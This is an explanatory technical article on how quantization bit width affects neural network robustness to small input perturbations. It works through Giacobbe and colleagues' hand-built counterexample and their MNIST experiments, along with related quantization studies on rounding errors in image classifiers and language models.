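# How neural network robustness changes with bit width, and how to choose a width that is safe

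## Bit width, quantization and robustness

Quantization means storing and computing a neural network with values from a small fixed set, so that each number takes few bits. The bit width is the number of bits used for each number. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers and then run them at 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. A network is robust at an input if no small change to the input changes its answer. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that robustness need not fall steadily as bits are removed, even though every number in the network becomes coarser. A network can be robust at one width and vulnerable to attack at both a wider and a narrower one.

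### What fewer bits buy

The most obvious benefit of a smaller bit width is that the model needs less memory. In Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, the weights of a language model with 27 billion parameters shrink from 54 GB at 16 bits to 14.1 GB at 4 bits, which lets the model run on a single consumer graphics card.

Using fewer bits also makes a network faster and reduces its energy use. Running a network consists mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, and most of the energy goes to this arithmetic and to moving the numbers in and out of memory. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) estimates that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, because the computation needed for digital arithmetic can grow with the square of the number of bits.

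Measured savings are smaller and less regular. Shi and Ding (2025), in *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization*, tested eleven quantization methods on Llama-2 language models serving live requests. Quantization cut the slowest response times by up to 70% and improved energy efficiency by up to 30%, but two of the methods used more energy than the 16-bit original on short coding tasks. Basta (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, measured savings of up to four times against 32-bit models on short outputs, but warns that the savings can vanish if the software spends too long converting weights back to a wider format.

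That conversion is common, so "a 4-bit model" may describe only how the weights are stored, not how the computer multiplies them. For example, Apple's Neural Engine, the accelerator in iPhones and Macs, expands compressed weights to 16-bit floating-point numbers before multiplying them, according to *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026). This scheme still saves energy because fewer bytes travel from memory. Halving the weight bytes saves 20% of the energy per token, according to *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine* (2026). But the scheme rounds in different places than integer arithmetic does, and this difference will matter a great deal below.

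### From a real number to an integer

The simplest scheme is fixed-point arithmetic. To store a real number $a$ with $F$ bits after the binary point, multiply it by $2^F$, round to an integer, and keep the integer:

$$\bar a = \mathrm{rnd}(2^F a), \qquad a \approx 2^{-F}\,\bar a.$$

This is the QF format: Q1 has one bit after the point, Q2 two, and so on. Neighbouring values are $2^{-F}$ apart. Here is 0.7 in four formats, with rounding to the nearest integer:

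| Format | 0.7 × 2^F | Stored integer | Value it stands for | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Q2 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Q3 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Q4 | 11.2 | 11 | 0.6875 | −0.0125 |

The rounding error is the quantized value minus the original. (Some papers use the opposite sign, including *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).) The size of the error is at most half a step, $2^{-(F+1)}$, so each added bit halves this bound. Adding a bit may or may not change the error's sign.

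The total width $B$ also includes the sign and the whole-number part. Giacobbe and colleagues compared networks of 6 to 10 bits in formats Q2 to Q6, which always leaves four bits for the sign and whole-number part. "7 bits" and "Q3" therefore refer to the same network in their experiments.

Fixed point is a special case of a more general recipe. Nagel and colleagues write it with a step size $s$ and an integer offset $z$:

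$$x_{\text{int}} = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{rnd}(x/s) + z;\; 0,\; 2^b-1\right), \qquad \hat x = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z).$$

Clamping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. QF arithmetic is the case $s = 2^{-F}$ and $z = 0$, with a range that includes negative integers. It suits hardware because dividing by a power of two only shifts the bits. For a given width, a larger step size $s$ covers a wider range, so fewer large values are clipped, but it rounds more coarsely.

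The number of values that share a step size is also a choice, and it can matter more than the bit width. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, rounded the weights of one text model to 4 bits in several ways and measured what share of its decisions changed. The share was 76% when each weight matrix had a single step size, 9.6% when each output channel had its own, and 5.5% when each group of 32 weights had its own. All of these are 4-bit models, so the bit width alone does not specify a quantized network.

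### What a quantized neuron computes

An ordinary neuron takes the weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. Giacobbe and colleagues use one that replaces negative results by 0 and caps results at a limit $N$. In QF arithmetic the same neuron works on integers only:

$$\bar x_i = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\bar b_i + \mathrm{int}\left(2^{-F}\sum_j \bar w_{ij}\,\bar x_j\right);\; 0,\; 2^F N\right).$$

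The rule takes four steps:

1. Multiply each incoming integer by its integer weight and add up the products.
2. Shift the sum right by $F$ bits and drop what falls off the end. The shift is necessary because each product carries the factor $2^F$ twice, once from the weight and once from the input.
3. Add the integer bias.
4. Clamp the result between 0 and $2^F N$.

Take a neuron in Q2 with inputs 0.75 and 1.25, weights 0.5 and 0.75, and bias 0.25. As integers these are 3 and 5, 2 and 3, and 1. The sum of products is 6 + 15 = 21. Shifting right by two bits divides by 4, which gives 5.25, and the truncation leaves 5. With the bias the result is 6, which stands for 1.5. The exact answer is 1.5625. Every number that went into this neuron fits Q2 perfectly, so the whole loss came from step 2, and the same step occurs in every neuron of every layer. (In Q4 this particular neuron comes out exact.)

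Real networks also lose precision earlier, when their weights and biases are quantized. Overflow is usually not a problem, because designers make the register that holds the running sum much wider than its inputs, typically 32 bits for 8-bit numbers.

Giacobbe and colleagues define truncation as rounding toward zero but implement it as an arithmetic shift, which can give a different result for negative sums. For example, −21 divided by 4 is −5.25, which rounds toward zero to −5, but shifting −21 right by two bits gives −6. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) always rounds down, and it adds the bias before scaling instead of after. A difference of one unit in one neuron can change which of two outputs is larger, so a proof about a quantized network has to follow the hardware's exact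 conventions.

### When to quantize, and what

Post-training quantization rounds the values in a finished network, with little or no further data. Nagel and colleagues found that in most cases this is enough to reach 8 bits with close to the original accuracy. Below 8 bits, developers often use quantization-aware training, which keeps a full-precision copy of the weights but computes each prediction during training with a rounded copy, so the network adapts to its own rounding errors. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would give the learning algorithm no signal for adjusting the weights. The usual workaround is to compute the weight updates as if the rounding step were not there. Google applied quantization-aware training to Gemma 3 for about 5,000 steps and reports that it cut the loss in predictive quality at 4 bits by 54%.

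Post-training quantization produces the 6-bit and 10-bit networks by rounding the same weights. If developers instead train a separate network for each width, the networks also differ in what they learned, so a gap in robustness between them may not come from rounding at all.

Developers can quantize three kinds of numbers, separately or together:

- **Weights** are fixed once training ends, so their rounding errors are the same for every input.
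- **Activations** are the values that neurons pass on to the next layer. They change with the input, and a few very large ones can stretch the range so far that all the others share a handful of levels.
- **The key-value cache** exists only in language models. It holds intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model need not recompute them for each new word, and it grows with the length of the text. The model reads these entries again and again, which lets errors build up over a long answer.

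A label such as W4A8KV4 means 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit cache.

### Attacks, robust samples and margin

A classifier has one output score per class and picks the class with the largest. An attack, or adversarial example, is an input within an allowed distance of a given input that makes the network change its answer. Researchers often measure the distance in the maximum norm, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. An input $a$ is a robust sample of the network $f$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if, for every possible input $y$,

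$$\|a - y\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(y)) = \mathrm{class}(f(a)).$$

Giacobbe and colleagues checked this for images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and 8-bit grey levels, using $\varepsilon = 1$ for most of them. Each pixel can then change by at most one grey level, which a person would not notice. That still allows up to $3^{784}$ possible images, a number with 375 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

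The exact definition of robustness matters when values are integers. Lechner and colleagues require the distance to be strictly less than $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon = 1$ allows no change to the image. The definition also needs a rule for ties between scores, which matter more at small widths because the scores can take fewer values.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are also robust. Correctness is a separate condition because the formula ignores it, so a network that labeled every image a 3 would be robust on every input.

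Whether an answer survives a disturbance depends on its margin, the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. For an input $x$ with winning class $c$,

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{k \ne c} f_k(x).$$

In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) use this quantity to describe how much a network's stored numbers can be damaged before it errs. If quantization moves no score by more than $\delta$, an answer with a margin above $2\delta$ cannot change, because at worst the winning score falls by $\delta$ and the runner-up's rises by $\delta$.

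Most answers that change after quantization had small margins beforehand. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score the answers of language models, and treats quantization as random noise of spread $\sigma$ on the margin $m$. The chance of a changed decision is then $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins below $2\sigma$. The formula can underestimate how often decisions change. When general-purpose language models acted as judges, one changed 37.6% of its decisions, while the formula predicted 23.6%.

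An attacker searches within the allowed distance of an input for the point where the margin is smallest, and the input is robust only if the network still predicts its original class there. Robustness is therefore more sensitive to rounding than accuracy is, because it depends on the points where a small rounding error is most likely to change the predicted class.

### The expectation under test

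A quantity is monotonic in bit width if it either never decreases or never increases as bits are added. A pass-or-fail property that holds at $b$ bits is expected to hold at every larger number of bits, so a network that fails at some width should also fail at every smaller one.

The case for believing it is the shrinking error bound. *QuantiBias* (2026) turns it into a formula by letting the spread of the noise halve with each bit, $\sigma^2 = \kappa\,2^{-2b}$, where $\kappa$ reflects how strongly the weights influence the margin in question. Keeping the chance of a changed answer at or below $\alpha$ then requires

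$$b \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\kappa\, z_{1-\alpha}^2}{m^2},$$

with $z_{1-\alpha}$ the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Halving the margin costs one more bit. Above the threshold every width is safe, which is exactly the monotonic picture. But the formula averages over random rounding errors, and a deployed network has one particular set of them, which may push a given margin the wrong way at 9 bits and the right way at 7. *QuantiBias* itself describes the threshold as an average-case floor and not a worst-case certificate.

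The expectation that robustness increases with bit width can fail for a single attack, a single input, or overall robust accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues found that a perturbed image that fools a network at one width may not fool it at another, even if both versions are vulnerable near the same original image. Some images were robust at 7 bits in their digit classifier but open to attack at 9 and 10. Overall robust accuracy never dropped in that experiment when bits were added.

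If adding bits never caused a correctly classified perturbed image to be misclassified, no input could lose its robustness, and the rate of robust accuracy could not fall. But the rate can rise even when some inputs lose their robustness. For example, if an extra bit makes five inputs in a hundred robust and three others no longer robust, the rate rises by two points. Rising robust accuracy is therefore no evidence about any particular input. Giacobbe and colleagues give a hand-built network with four hidden neurons in which adding bits does cause such an error, but an example like this is no evidence about rates.

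If robustness always carried over from a narrower bit width to a wider one, an engineer could prove a network robust at the narrowest acceptable width and ship it at any wider one. Where it doesn't carry over, the engineer has to check the exact network that will run.

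## Why adding bits can remove or restore robustness

The counterexample that Giacobbe and colleagues built is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input $a$, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden neurons form a chain:

$$h_1 = \tfrac12, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac32\,h_1, \qquad h_3 = 1 - h_2, \qquad h_4 = \tfrac32\,h_3.$$

The top output is $8h_4$ and the bottom output is the input. The weight from the input to the chain is 0, so the top output is the same for every input. It acts as a threshold, because the network picks the top class for inputs below it and the bottom class for inputs above it. In the real-valued network, this threshold is 3.

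All the weights and biases are multiples of 1/2, so Q1 and every finer format store them exactly. The only error comes from truncating each weighted sum.

### The threshold in Q1, Q2 and Q3

In Q1, an integer n represents n/2, so $h_1$ is stored as 1 and the weight 3/2 as 3. Their product is 3, which a one-bit shift halves to 1.5 and truncation reduces to 1. So $h_2$ is 1/2 instead of 3/4. The next neuron subtracts this from 1 and gets 1/2 instead of 1/4. The last hidden neuron repeats the calculation of $h_2$ and again gets 1/2, instead of 3/8. Multiplying by 8 gives a threshold of 4.

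In Q2 the integers count quarters. The integer for $h_1$ is 2, the weight is 6, and the product 12 divided by 4 is exactly 3. So $h_2 = 3/4$ and $h_3 = 1/4$ are correct. Truncation first loses precision at $h_4$. There, 6 × 1 = 6 becomes 1.5 after the shift, and truncation leaves 1, which stands for 1/4. The threshold is 2.

Q3 loses nothing, because all four hidden values are multiples of 1/8.

| Value | Real-valued | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
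|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $h_2$ | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $h_3$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $h_4$ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Top output (threshold) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

As bits are added, the threshold moves from 4 to 2 to 3, and it stays at 3 in every finer format. (One sentence in the paper gives the limits for Q3 and Q1 as 3/8 and 1/2. Those are the values of $h_4$, before the multiplication by 8.)

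### Three failures from one threshold

All three formats put the input 3/2 in the top class. An attacker who can move it by at most 1 can reach any value from 1/2 to 5/2. The thresholds in Q1 and Q3 are 4 and 3, so no value in that range changes the answer. The threshold in Q2 is 2, so moving the input to 5/2 does change it. The input is therefore robust at the narrowest width, vulnerable at the next, and robust again at the widest.

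The input 9/2 belongs to the bottom class in all three formats. With an allowed distance of 2, the attacker can reach values from 5/2 to 13/2 and needs one below the threshold to change the class. The lowest of these, 5/2, is below the threshold in Q1 and Q3 but above the threshold of 2 in Q2. Only Q2 is robust at this input, so moving from Q2 to Q3 removes the robustness.

| Input and distance | Reachable values | Q1 (threshold 4) | Q2 (threshold 2) | Q3 (threshold 3) |
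|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2, distance 1 | 1/2 to 5/2 | robust | attack at 5/2 | robust |
| 9/2, distance 2 | 5/2 to 13/2 | attacks at 5/2 and 7/2 | robust | attack at 5/2 |

In the third failure, Q1 and Q3 are both vulnerable near 9/2 but don't share all their attacks. The value 7/2 is an attack in Q1, because it lies below 4, but harmless in Q3, because it lies above 3. A tester who found 7/2 in Q1 and replayed it in Q3 would see the correct answer and might wrongly conclude that Q3 is robust. The value 5/2 is even more misleading for a tester who replays attacks, because it fools the network in Q1, fails in Q2 and works again in Q3.

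The real-valued network has the same threshold as Q3, so checking it instead of the Q2 network gives the wrong verdict on both inputs. A proof that the real-valued network is robust at 3/2 would be correct, but the Q2 network could still be attacked there. Near 9/2, an attack that works on the real-valued network would fail on the Q2 network.

### Why the sign of the error matters

The Q1 threshold is too high by 1 and the Q2 threshold is too low by 1, so the two errors have opposite effects on each input. Raising the threshold moves it away from 3/2 and toward 9/2, which makes the classification of 3/2 more robust and that of 9/2 less robust. Neither format is more robust in general.

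It may seem odd that the errors differ in sign at all, because truncation of a positive number always rounds down. The explanation is the weight of −1 between $h_2$ and $h_3$. An error in $h_2$ passes through the weights −1, 3/2 and 8 on its way to the top output, so it arrives there multiplied by −12. An error in $h_4$ arrives multiplied by 8. If $e_2$ and $e_4$ are the truncation errors made at those two neurons, the error in the threshold is

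$$\Delta = -12\,e_2 + 8\,e_4.$$

- In Q1, $e_2 = -\tfrac14$ and $e_4 = -\tfrac14$, so $\Delta = 3 - 2 = +1$.
- In Q2, $e_2 = 0$ and $e_4 = -\tfrac18$, so $\Delta = -1$.
- In Q3 both errors are 0, so $\Delta = 0$.

Moving from Q1 to Q2 removes the error at $h_2$, which had pushed the threshold up, but only halves the error at $h_4$, which pushes it down. The extra bit shrinks both errors, yet the threshold moves from above the correct value to below it.

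If all weights were non-negative and every format stored the inputs exactly, adding bits would only raise each truncated output toward its exact value, never lower it. But a classifier compares outputs, and two outputs can rise at different widths, so which output is largest can still change back and forth as bits are added.

The same formula shows why the argument from shrinking error bounds fails. Truncation loses less than one unit, $2^{-F}$, at each neuron, so $|\Delta|$ is below $20 \times 2^{-F}$. That bound is 10 in Q1, 5 in Q2 and 2.5 in Q3, while the actual errors are +1, −1 and 0. The bound limits how far the threshold can move but not in which direction, so it guarantees a particular answer only when it is smaller than the margin. For the input 3/2 and distance 1, this holds from Q6 onward.

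Rounding to the nearest value doesn't fix the problem. Giacobbe and colleagues note that the same failures occur under that rule, and this happens to robustness in their network. With halves rounded up, $h_2$ becomes 1 in Q1, so $h_3$, $h_4$ and the threshold are all 0. In Q2, $h_4$ rounds from 3/8 up to 1/2, which gives a threshold of 4. The thresholds for Q1, Q2 and Q3 are now 0, 4 and 3, compared with 4, 2 and 3 under truncation. If the input is 9/2 and the allowed distance is 1, the lowest reachable value is 7/2. With the same weights and bit widths, Q1 is then the only vulnerable format under truncation, and Q2 is the only one under rounding to nearest.

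### Signs and compounding in real networks

Errors can arise in two places in the hand-built network, but in thousands or billions of places in a trained network. With that many errors, their signs may still matter or may average out.

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, tested this on ResNet18, an image classifier. They quantized only the first layer's weights, to 4 bits. They kept the grid and bit width fixed and varied only whether they rounded each weight up or down.

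| Rounding of the first layer | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Each weight to the nearest value | 52.29% |
| All weights up | 0.10% |
| All weights down | 0.10% |
| Random choices, average of 100 | 52.06% |
| Random choices, best of 100 | 63.06% |

Rounding every weight in the same direction reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes. Of the 100 random rounding choices, 48 beat rounding to nearest, even though rounding to nearest makes the smallest possible error in each weight.

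The paper explains this with two weights whose errors $\Delta w_1$ and $\Delta w_2$ raise the loss in proportion to

$$\Delta w_1^2 + \Delta w_2^2 + \Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2.$$

The squared terms depend only on the sizes of the errors, but the last term is negative when the errors have opposite signs. Suppose the grid step is 1 and rounding to nearest gives both weights an error of +0.4, so the loss is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.48. Rounding the second weight to the farther grid value instead changes its error to −0.6, which makes that weight less accurate but lowers the loss to 0.16 + 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.28.

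In this experiment, changing only the signs of the rounding errors changed ResNet18's accuracy by more than ten points. The experiment held the width fixed and measured accuracy, not robustness, but changing the width also changes these signs. An added bit shrinks the typical error, but it can also replace a set of signs that happens to preserve accuracy with one that lowers it.

Depth also matters because rounding errors can accumulate across layers. In the later white paper, Nagel and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 52.29% to 23.99% when they rounded every layer to nearest instead of only the first. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each block adds its output to a running vector called the hidden state. An error made in one block therefore stays in the sum unless a later block offsets it. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026)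 writes the total error as the sum of the errors from each block. These errors accumulate with depth if they have a consistent direction, but partly cancel if their signs are random.

Errors in trained language models cancel more than they would by chance. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 blocks, before and after rounding its weights to a 4-bit floating-point format, then did the same for a copy of the model with random weights. Rounding changed the individual weights by nearly the same relative amount in both, but the final error was 5.5 times larger in the random copy. The size of the rounding errors in the weights therefore can't explain the difference.

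What differed was the direction of the new errors. If a block inherits an error $e$ and adds a new error $u$, the squared size of the result is

$$\|e + u\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \|u\|^2 + 2\,\langle e, u\rangle,$$

and the last term is negative when the new error points against the old one. In the trained model, over the first 48 blocks, this term cancelled about half of the growth that the new errors would otherwise have caused. In the random copy it was close to zero. To check that the cancellation was really responsible, Chen and colleagues intervened in blocks 17 to 48 and changed the direction of each new error without changing its size. Turning the new errors perpendicular to the inherited ones raised the final relative error 2.94 times. Reversing them wherever they had been cancelling raised it 8.41 times.

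This effect occurs on a small scale in the Q1 network. At $h_4$, the inherited error is $+\tfrac38$ and the new truncation error is $-\tfrac14$, for a total of $+\tfrac18$. If the new error had been $+\tfrac14$, the total would have been $\tfrac58$ and the threshold 8 instead of 4.

Later layers also amplify or damp the error they receive from earlier ones. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this with a propagation gain, which is above 1 when a block amplifies the accumulated relative error and below 1 when the block damps it. The gain stayed above 1 in the middle layers of the smaller Qwen3 models, while the larger models mostly passed the error on unchanged or damped it slightly. Inherited error made up most of the total error at early, middle and late stages. In the hand-built network, the corresponding factors are the weights 3/2 and 8, which turn a loss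 of 1/4 at one neuron into a shift of 3 at the output.

These studies show that both features of the hand-built example, signs that matter and errors that later layers amplify or cancel, are common in trained networks. The cancellation helps explain why quantized models usually work as well as they do. But the studies measure internal errors, not attacks, so they don't show that any of these models is less robust with more bits.

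### Nested and non-nested grids

So far, the extra bit has never made an individual number less accurate. Whether that holds in general depends on how the values representable at the larger width line up with those at the smaller one.

The QF grids are nested, so each one contains all the values of the coarser ones. For example, every multiple of 1/2 is also a multiple of 1/4, and every multiple of 1/4 is a multiple of 1/8. When a number within range moves to a finer grid, its old rounded value is still available, so the nearest value is never farther away than before.

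The direction of the error can still change. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 in Q1, 1/4 in Q2 and 3/8 in Q3. The errors are +3/16, −1/16 and +1/16. (In Q3 the number lies exactly halfway between 1/4 and 3/8, so the last step needs a rule that rounds ties up.) The number 1/3 doesn't depend on ties, and its error changes sign with every added bit:

| Format | 1/3 rounds to | Rounding error |
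|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1/2 | +0.1667 |
| Q2 | 1/4 | −0.0833 |
| Q3 | 3/8 | +0.0417 |
| Q4 | 5/16 | −0.0208 |
| Q5 | 11/32 | +0.0104 |
| Q6 | 21/64 | −0.0052 |

Suppose the winning score at an attacker's best point equals this number, and the runner-up's score is 0.01 lower and has no rounding error. The margin is then 0.01 plus the winning score's rounding error. It is positive in Q1, negative in Q2, positive in Q3, negative in Q4, and positive from Q5 onward. A single weight on a nested grid, with an error that halves at every step, can therefore make robustness alternate four times before it settles.

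Many quantizers use grids that are not nested. In symmetric integer quantization, the range runs from $-M$ to $M$ and a width of $b$ bits gives $2^{b-1} - 1$ positive levels. The step size is $M/(2^{b-1}-1)$, which is the formula in *Q-Rater* (2021), a method for choosing how to round. The number of levels goes 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, and a grid of sevenths doesn't contain a grid of thirds. One third of the maximum therefore gets worse when a fourth bit arrives:

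| Bits | Positive levels | Nearest value to 1/3 of the maximum | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 2/7 | −0.048 |
| 5 | 15 | 5/15 | 0 |
| 6 | 31 | 10/31 | −0.011 |
| 7 | 63 | 21/63 | 0 |
| 8 | 127 | 42/127 | −0.003 |

The two most common widths, 4 and 8 bits, don't nest either. The 4-bit grid has 7 steps from zero to the maximum, and the 8-bit grid has 127. Because 7 doesn't divide 127, two grids with the same maximum share only zero and the two ends of the range. A weight at 3/7 of the maximum is exact at 4 bits, but at 8 bits it is off by 0.003 of the maximum. The worst-case error still shrinks with every bit, but the error of a particular weight may grow, which is another way a network can lose robustness when the width increases.

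Some recent methods for language models nest the grids on purpose, mainly so that one stored copy can serve several widths. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-by-Bit*, obtain 4-bit and 2-bit weights by deleting the last bits of an 8-bit integer while keeping the same scale. *BitNest* (2026) instead fixes the 4-bit weights first, then adds a 4-bit correction with a step one sixteenth as large, so the 4-bit values are an exact subset of the 8-bit ones.

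*MatGPTQ* (2026) points out that deleting bits always puts a weight at the lower edge of its cell, the group of fine values that share one coarse value. All the errors then point the same way, a drawback that the ResNet18 experiment makes easy to understand. *ELMoE-3D* (2026) adds half a unit to the shortened weight, which makes the error close to that of ordinary rounding, and *MatGPTQ* likewise moves each value to the center of its cell.

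Centering reduces the typical error, but it can remove the guarantee that more bits never increase the error of an individual weight. For example, a weight with the 8-bit code 7 falls in a 4-bit cell that holds the codes 0 to 15. The center of that cell is 7.5, so the error is +0.5. At 6 bits the cell holds 4 to 7 and its center is 5.5, so the error is −1.5. The error grows because the smaller cell lies inside the larger one but its center is farther from the weight. Without centering, the errors would have been −7 at 4 bits and −3 at 6 bits, which are much larger but shrink as bits are added.

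Even perfectly nested grids would only prevent added bits from making individual numbers less accurate. The hand-built network uses only nested grids and stores every weight exactly, yet it still gains and loses robustness as bits are added.

### What the example proves

This one counterexample shows that neither robustness nor vulnerability at one bit width implies the same property at a wider or a narrower one. Verification tools and search procedures therefore cannot assume that either property carries over between widths without adding a condition on the network.

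There is no number of bits above which every network behaves monotonically. Q3 already computes this network exactly, but the same behavior can be moved to finer formats. Replacing the constant 1/2 in $h_1$ by $\tfrac12 \times 2^{-k}$, the bias 1 in $h_3$ by $2^{-k}$, and the final weight 8 by $8 \times 2^k$ makes the hidden neurons go through the same integers as before, but $k$ bits later. With $k = 7$, the thresholds 4, 2 and 3 appear in Q8, Q9 and Q10. This requires a final weight of 1,024, or several layers that multiply up to it, because rounding errors at finer formats are so small that only a large amplification or a very small margin lets them change an answer.

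The example doesn't show how often this happens. Instead of training the weights, its designers chose the constants so that the truncation errors would fall on opposite sides, and they could place the inputs near the resulting thresholds. In a trained network, the change in an input's margin is the sum of many errors, most of which shrink as bits are added. The input loses its robustness at a wider width only if that sum reduces the margin below zero.

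Giacobbe and colleagues write that rounding makes the robustness of networks at different widths "independent of one another". This is logically true, since the result at one width doesn't imply the result at another, but it doesn't mean the results are statistically independent. Networks made by rounding the same trained weights approximate the same function, so their robustness results for a given input should agree much more often than chance, though how often they disagree has to be measured.

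## Accuracy and robustness can call for different bit widths

Engineers usually require a quantized network to reach a minimum accuracy on test data, which is easy to measure. But a network can meet this requirement at a bit width where an attacker can still change too many of its correct answers. Giacobbe and colleagues compared accuracy and robustness on their digit classifier. They used a solver that determines whether any attack exists for each image, so their robustness figures are exact for the images the solver could decide.

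### The digit classifier at five widths

The network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons. Giacobbe and colleagues trained it once in floating point on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then rounded the same weights to each bit width. They tested 300 images, allowing each pixel to change by one grey level in the first 200 and by two in the other 100. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 with a result at every width. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

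| Bits | Correct | Correct and robust | Correct but attackable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% (179) | 69.7% (170) | 9 |
| 7 | 91.8% (224) | 86.5% (211) | 13 |
| 8 | 92.2% (225) | 88.9% (217) | 8 |
| 9 | 94.3% (230) | 91.4% (223) | 7 |
| 10 | 95.5% (233) | 91.4% (223) | 10 |
| Real-valued | 94.7% (231) | 91.4% (223) | 8 |

If the requirement is 90%, accuracy meets it at 7 bits and robust accuracy only at 9. An engineer who tested accuracy alone could ship the 7-bit network, which is wrong or attackable on 33 of the 244 images. (The paper puts the gap between the two rates at 3 to 4 points at every width, but at 7 bits it is 5.3.)

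The two-bit difference is uncertain. The 8-bit network misses the 90% mark for robust accuracy by three images out of 244, and the standard error is about two points. Another sample could easily have shown that 8 bits is enough, or that none of the five widths is. The accuracy result is more certain, because 7 bits is also the narrowest width that exceeds 90% on the full test set.

The 56 undecided images add more uncertainty because they may not be typical. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster exact verifier, which timed out most often when the allowed distance was close to the largest one an image could withstand. If the same is true here, the undecided images are disproportionately borderline cases. Robust accuracy at 9 bits would be 74% of all 300 images if none of the 56 were robust, and 93% if all were.

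The result also depends on how a study treats misclassified images. The formal definition of a robust sample ignores correctness, but Giacobbe and colleagues appear to have counted misclassified images as failures. When the width drops from 10 bits to 6, the network has 54 fewer correct answers and 53 fewer robust ones, as would be expected if every wrong answer also counted against robustness.

The share of correctly classified images that are robust, which the paper does not report, is 95% at 6 bits, 94% at 7, 96% at 8, 97% at 9 and 96% at 10. By this measure, the 6-bit network looks about as good as the others, although it misclassifies a quarter of the images. The share also falls twice as the width grows, but only because of a few images.

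### When the real-valued network gives the wrong verdict

Giacobbe and colleagues also checked the same images on the real-valued network, using Reluplex, a verifier that works with real-number arithmetic. If its verdicts carried over, one check would be enough for every width. Here "robust" again means correct and robust:

| Bits | Robust in both | Robust only in the real-valued network | Robust only in the quantized network | Robust in neither |
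|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The real-valued network's verdict was wrong for 69 images at 6 bits, 20 at 7 bits, 8 at 8 bits, and 2 each at 9 and 10 bits. Most of the 6-bit cases are plain misclassifications. Only 9 correctly classified images are attackable at that width, so the network misclassifies at least 52 of the 61 images that lost their robustness even without an attack. An ordinary accuracy test would catch these. At 7 bits, up to 13 of the 16 images that lost their robustness could be ones the network classifies correctly until an attacker changes them, and an accuracy test would miss all of these.

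At 9 and 10 bits, the quantized and real-valued networks have the same robust accuracy, 223 out of 244, but their results differ on two images. One is robust only before quantization and the other only after it, so the total stays the same.

Even where both networks are vulnerable, an attack on one may not work on the other. Among the images in the last column, the attacks on the real-valued network that failed on the quantized one were 1 of 13 at 6 bits (8%), 1 of 17 at 7 bits (6%), 2 of 20 at 8 bits (10%), and 4 of 20 at both 9 and 10 bits (20%). These counts are too small to establish a trend, although Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that attacks need to be more targeted at higher precision. The totals probably include about a dozen images that the real-valued network misclassifies even without an attack, so the failure rate among genuine attacks could be higher.

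### Images that lose robustness at a wider width

Giacobbe and colleagues don't say how many images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable to attack at 9 and 10, though their comparison with the real-valued network narrows the number down.

1. The real-valued network is not robust on 21 of the 244 images.
2. The 7-bit network is robust on 4 of these 21, and the 9-bit network on only 1. At least 3 images therefore lose their robustness between 7 and 9 bits.
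3. Only one other image could join them, because the 9-bit network fails on just one image where the real-valued network is robust. The most that can lose robustness is therefore 4 + 1 = 5.

Robust accuracy rises by 12 images between these widths, so 15 to 17 images must have become robust while 3 to 5 lost robustness. The same calculation from 6 to 10 bits gives 60 to 62 images gained and 7 to 9 lost. About 3% of the images therefore lost robustness as the width increased, contrary to the expectation that more bits can only help. Between 9 and 10 bits, at most 2 images did. These counts don't separate images that the wider network misclassifies without an attack from those it misclassifies only under attack.

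For this network, robustness at one width is a good but imperfect guide to robustness at a wider one. Of the 211 images that are robust at 7 bits, at least 206 are still robust at 9. An engineer who cares about the overall robustness rate could reasonably accept this, but not one who needs a particular image to be safe.

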